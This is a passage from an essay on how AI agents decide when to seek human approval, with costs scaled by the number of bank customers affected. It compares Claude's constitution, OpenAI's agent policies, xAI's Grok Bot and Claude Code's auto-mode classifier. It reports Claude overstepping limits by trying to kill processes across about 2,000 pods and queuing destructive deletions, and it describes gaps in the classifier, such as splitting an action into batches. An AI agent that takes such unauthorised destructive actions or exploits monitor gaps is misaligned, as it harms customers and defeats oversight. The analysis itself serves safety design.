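The vagueness is deliberate, because Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, which fail in unforeseen situations. But they also think clear rules make most sense when errors are very costly or when individual judgment may not be robust enough. Both conditions seem to hold for bulk changes at a bank, partly because a model's sense of scale can shift with the wording of a request. By the constitution's criteria, a bank therefore has good reason to set a fixed rule based on the number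 of customers affected.

The guidance also gives reasons both for and against asking for approval. It treats needless check-ins during simple tasks as a fault, but it also treats severe or irreversible harm as a fault, even when the user asked for the action. It holds Claude to a higher standard for actions it takes on its own initiative, so an agent that picks 10,000 accounts itself should be more careful than one that receives the list from a manager.

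The web version of Claude's constitution, by Askell and colleagues, had the same eight factors in late November 2026. They expect the document to change in important ways. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger thezvi objects that the constitution doesn't settle who controls changes or who must approve them. If a bank relied on Claude's own judgment of how many people an action would affect, an update the bank had no say in could change that judgment.

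### Imagining 1,000 users

Askell and colleagues also suggest that, for borderline requests, Claude should imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and ask what response would be best for all of them. Their example is a question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most senders are probably curious or worried about safety, and the information is easy to find, so Claude can explain what not to combine. It should be more hesitant if the message asks for step-by-step instructions for making the gas.

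Because many people send Claude similar messages, its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline them even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to harm others. Other tasks are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because the answer could do little damage.

The best reply doesn't depend on how many senders we imagine. Suppose one sender in 1,000 would use an answer to cause a loss of 500, while each of the others gains 1. The gains total 999, so Claude should answer. With a million senders, the gains and the losses are both 1,000 times as large, and Claude should still answer. Imagining 1,000 senders helps because a one-in-1,000 chance of harm is harder to ignore when it means that one of them gets hurt than when there is only one user.

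The number of people affected does matter for human review. If the bank's earlier figures applied to replies, reviewing a single reply would be worthwhile when the chance of a mistake was above one in 50. But if Claude would answer 1,000 people the same way, one review of how it handles the question protects all of them, and on a linear rule the threshold falls to one in 50,000. So an ordinary reply that affects one person belongs to a policy with a much larger N. That review naturally comes before Anthropic releases the model, since a person in a chat won't wait for somebody to approve the answer.

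The number of people affected by how a model interprets an instruction is the number of agents given that instruction multiplied by the number of people each agent affects. If 1,000 banks tell their Claude agents to "tidy up inactive accounts" and each agent closes 10,000 accounts, Claude's interpretation of that phrase affects 10 million customers. Each bank can see only its own 10,000. Anthropic is therefore better placed than any bank to test how Claude interprets common ambiguous instructions, but each bank is better placed to know what its own staff meant.

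Askell and colleagues point out that thinking in terms of policies can also help when a user splits a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces.

### What OpenAI's agents ask about

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) requires an agent and its user to agree on a scope before the agent works alone. The scope defines which goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI suggests recording this in a form with fields for permitted tools, a deadline and a maximum cost. In one example, an agent planning a business trip to London proposes a $4,000 limit and asks the user to confirm it before booking anything.

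Money gets a step threshold. The suggested form has no field for the number of people affected, but a bank could add one. OpenAI already requires sub-agents to work under the same scope, so a limit of 5,000 customers could cover all of them, as long as software adds up the number of customers each one affects.

Within the scope, the agent should prefer actions that are easy to reverse and that disrupt people as little as possible, including people who aren't its users. Before an irreversible step, it can back up data or do a dry run. If asked to delete old promotional emails, for example, it should offer to archive them instead. OpenAI also warns that a scope so narrow that the agent keeps asking about trivial things could train users to confirm everything automatically.

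OpenAI added these principles in September 2025. The summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 updates in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to them, although both updates included minor edits.

OpenAI's products apply the principles to prompts differently. ChatGPT agent, released in 2025, pauses for clarification or confirmation "when needed", according to an OpenAI help page. Workspace agents, which companies build for their staff, are stricter. According to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*, any action that writes data needs human approval by default, though the agent's builder can change this. The default doesn't depend on the number of people affected, so correcting one phone number needs approval just as overwriting a million records does.

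OpenAI launched Dots, its always-on personal agents, on 29 September 2026. They can schedule meetings, arrange travel and debug computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Reynar (2026) explains in *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* that when a dot looks for ways to help in the background, it uses tools that can read but not change anything. One early tester's dot found a forgotten invoice, prepared it, and sent it once he approved.

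In November, OpenAI's Dots AI agents gained a wallet that lets them make purchases. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*, describes the scan as a check on each purchase, so buying batteries requires the same check as buying a laptop. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

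Ignoring the number of people affected is reasonable for a shopping agent, because a bad purchase mostly hurts the person who pays for it. It is less reasonable for an agent that debugs a company's systems, where one command can affect every customer.

xAI's *Use Grok Bot* takes a similar approach for a rival agent. It recommends explicit limits for sending messages, publishing, payments, deletions, permissions, production changes and legal terms. It also recommends that the bot show the current value, the proposed value and the expected impact before it asks. The expected impact would be a natural place for the number of customers.

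### How auto mode decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for approval before it ran commands or changed files. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began to replace most of these prompts with an automated check called auto mode, which became the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same default for most other Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier engineering post, describes how the check works:

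1. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can inspect and reverse later.
2. For most other actions, a separate model called a classifier makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick decision is to block, the classifier considers the same action again with more reasoning and makes the final decision.
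4. After a block, Claude looks for a safer method or asks the user. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, bring back manual approval.

The last stage is a step threshold that counts blocked actions instead of people. The classifier looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Its more than 20 default rules cover actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, turning off security logs, and changing shared resources or jobs that the agent didn't create. Anthropic refers to an action's "blast radius", or how far the damage could spread, but the rules it describes include no number of people, files or machines.

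During a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of programs running on a computer cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran. That was clearly the right decision, but it doesn't show that the classifier took the number of pods into account, because killing even one colleague's job would break the same rule.

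The classifier often doesn't have the number of people affected. In the engineering post's design, it reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results of those commands, so that hostile text in the results can't mislead it. The agent's next command may look the same whether a database query found one matching account or a million.

Anthropic has since begun giving the classifier the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work. A bank could likewise supply the number of accounts a change would affect, taken directly from its database. Anthropic's customers can already edit the list of rules, so the bank could then add one that blocks any change to more than 1,000 accounts until a human approves it.

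The classifier only partly accounts for agents splitting a large action into smaller ones. It treats commands joined in one line as a single action. If an agent sends ten batches as separate commands, the classifier checks each one separately. It has access to the earlier commands but keeps no running total of customers.

| System | When a human sees the action | Treatment of numbers |
|---|---|---|
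| Claude's constitution | When Claude judges it necessary | Breadth is one of eight factors, with no weight |
| Claude Code's auto mode | After repeated blocks, or when Claude asks | Rules mention bulk deletion but give no count |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | When an action falls outside the agreed scope | A limit for money, none for people |
| OpenAI's workspace agents | Before any action that writes data, by default | Flat |
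| Dots, for purchases | Before each purchase | Flat |
| xAI's Grok Bot | Before the types of action that the user lists | Expected impact may appear in the prompt |

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and found that it wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. On 52 real actions where Claude had gone further than the user wanted, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a piece of work, for example, may not mean that the agent can overwrite the work's history.

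### What people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced approval prompts. Users approved 97% of the prompts. Most commands are safe, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and the high approval rate doesn't prove that users weren't reading the prompts.

When Claude instead presented a plan for a whole task, users rejected 39% of the plans. They may well read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to object to. If each plan combined 16 separate decisions, and users objected to each decision 3% of the time, as they do with single commands, they would reject 39% of plans without reading any more carefully. Some rejections will be about taste rather than safety.

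Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. Users who turn off prompts because of many trivial requests also lose the prompt for a command that would delete a database.

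Anthropic then measured how many dangerous commands people catch. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

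Tired humans added little to what the classifier caught. They caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. If the two had made unrelated mistakes, the humans would have caught about 16. Sending every command to both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

People also blocked fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Some of this decline may be sensible, since a person who has seen 50 safe prompts has reason to expect the next one to be safe, but it still makes them more likely to approve a dangerous command when one appears.

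These testers risked nothing, because the code wasn't theirs. Developers working on their own company's systems might do better, although the testers knew about the evaluation, which should have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. But even people who caught three times as many of the commands as these testers did would have missed more than half.

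The company's evidence from real use is weaker. It had a model grade the harm, from 0 to 10, in each of a set of sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for reached at least 7 in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The scale also mixes severity with reach. Deleting rows from a live database scores 7, with no stated distinction between one customer's rows and a million customers'. The maximum of 10 is for irreversible harm to a whole company.

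Despite a catch rate of 13.6%, Anthropic recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. This advice makes more sense if such reviews are rare, because a developer who sees two prompts a day can read both.

### What one more prompt costs

Under the review rule, the minimum probability of a mistake that justifies a review becomes 3.4 times as high when the reviewer's catch rate c falls from 0.17 to 0.05. With the bank's costs given earlier, that minimum rises from about 6% to 20% for a single customer.

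The rule treats each request separately, so it doesn't account for how earlier prompts affect the reviewer's handling of later ones. Suppose a bank's reviewer gets 50 requests about single accounts, each with a 10% chance of a mistake, followed by a change to 10,000 accounts with a 1% chance. Suppose also that the reviewer's attention declines as the testers' did.

1. Each small request has an expected loss of 10. A fresh reviewer saves 1.7 of it at a cost of 1, so the rule favours asking.
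2. All 50 small reviews together save at most 85 and cost 50, a gain of no more than 35.
3. The large change has an expected loss of 10,000. A fresh reviewer would save 1,700 of it, and a tired one saves 500.
4. The small requests therefore gain at most 35 and lose 1,200.

Averaged over 50 requests, the lost attention adds 24 to the cost of each, bringing it to 25. A prompt about a single account is then not worthwhile even when a mistake is certain, because a fresh reviewer would save only 17. The bank therefore has a reason to ask less about small changes, even if it cares about every customer equally.

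The bank would save the 1,200 if it showed the reviewer the large change first, and it could still ask about the small ones afterward. It could also give large changes to someone who handles nothing else, or test reviewers' attention with planted mistakes. OpenAI's default of asking before every write action makes large changes easier to miss if a company leaves it on for an agent that makes many small edits.

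### One change under every rule

Suppose the bank's agent is about to lower the daily payment limit and estimates a one in 400 chance of a mistake. The table shows what a review would save under each scaling rule. The first figure in each cell is for a fresh reviewer, who catches 17% of mistakes, and the second is for a tired one, who catches 5%. A review costs 1, so the agent should ask for one when the figure is above 1.

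| Scaling rule | 1 customer | 1,000 customers | 1,000,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.01 |
| Logarithmic, 1 + ln N | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.2 |
| Square root | 0.04 / 0.01 | 1.3 / 0.4 | 43 / 13 |
| Linear | 0.04 / 0.01 | 43 / 13 | 42,500 / 12,500 |
| Severity test, then linear | 0.04 / 0.01 | 43 / 13 | 42,500 / 12,500 |
| Superlinear, N² | 0.04 / 0.01 | 42,500 / 12,500 | 43 billion / 13 billion |
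| Step threshold at 5,000 | 0.04 / 0.01 | 0.04 / 0.01 | Always review |

Every rule lets the agent act alone when one customer is affected, and all but the flat and logarithmic rules require a review when a million are. The choice of rule matters most between these extremes. At 1,000 customers, the linear rule clearly favours asking for a review, the step threshold doesn't, and the result under the square-root rule depends on whether the reviewer is tired.

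The severity test gives the same figures as the linear rule because a late fee is serious enough to pass it. The two would differ for a change that only slowed each payment by a fraction of a second.

Current agents already apply something like a severity test when they sort actions by type. A bank could keep that test and add a count of the people affected, but it would have to define severity by what happens to customers. If an agent checked only whether it could restore the old limits, it would classify this change as reversible, even though restoring a limit doesn't undo a bounced rent payment.

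### Alternatives to a prompt

An approval prompt can be worth showing and still be a poor safeguard. For a million customers, the expected loss from this change is 250,000, and a fresh reviewer reduces it only to 207,500. The bank has at least three better options.

Someone can review the plan once, before the agent starts. The plan would include the database query, the number of accounts, the worst plausible loss to one customer and the way to reverse the change. Software would then stop the agent if it exceeded the approved number of accounts. This limit is important because Anthropic's classifier made most of its mistakes by treating a user's consent as broader than it was, and an agent could do the same with an approved plan. The 39% rejection rate is encouraging, but it can't replace c in the formula because nobody has published how many dangerous plans people catch.

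The second option is staged release, in which the agent changes a small group of accounts, waits for problems, and continues only if none appear. Suppose a mistake would harm every customer, and each harmed customer has a 1% chance of reporting it before the next stage. If the first group has n customers, the number harmed by a mistake is on average

n + (N − n) × 0.99ⁿ.

A larger first group harms more people at once but makes it less likely that the bank hears nothing. The best size is about 220 customers out of 1,000, about 920 out of a million, and about 1,150 out of 10 million. The first group hardly needs to grow with the total number of customers, even though the stakes are proportional to the number of people affected.

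The third option is delay with undo. The agent schedules the change, tells customers about it, and cancels it if someone reports a problem. Nobody loses money before the first report, but every customer has to read a message. The next table includes a loss of 0.001 per customer for reading it and leaves out any loss from waiting.

| Check | 1 customer | 1,000 customers | 1,000,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
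| None | 0.25 | 250 | 250,000 |
| Prompt to a fresh reviewer | 1.2 | 209 | 207,500 |
| Prompt to a tired reviewer | 1.2 | 239 | 237,500 |
| Staged release | Not possible | About 76 | About 250 |
| Delay with notice | 0.25 | About 1 | About 1,000 |

Based on these figures, the agent should change a single account without asking and keep a record so that the bank can reverse the change. For 1,000 customers, notice and a delay work best. For a million, the bank should review the plan once and then release the change in stages, which is safer than a prompt for each batch.

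The advantage depends on mistakes showing up quickly and affecting many customers. A customer might not discover the lower limit until the rent is due, so each stage may have to last a month. If the fault affects only one customer in 1,000, a first group of 920 will probably include at most one affected customer, and the chance of a report is below 1%. The bank would then need much larger stages, or would need to include unusual accounts in the first group deliberately. The bank must also require someone to stop the release when a report arrives, or it will repeat Robodebt's mistake.

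Some actions can't be delayed or reversed. A bank can't give three days' notice before it freezes accounts to stop a fraud, and it can't recall an email or a payment to a stranger. xAI warns that an approval doesn't reverse work the bot has already completed, so if an agent asks for approval halfway through a task, the reviewer may have little left to decide.

Staged release also puts the risk on whoever goes first. If the bank picks the first group at random, every customer has the same small chance of being in it, and each faces less risk than if the bank changed every account at once. If the bank always starts with customers who rarely complain, it exposes the same people every time and is less likely to hear about a mistake.
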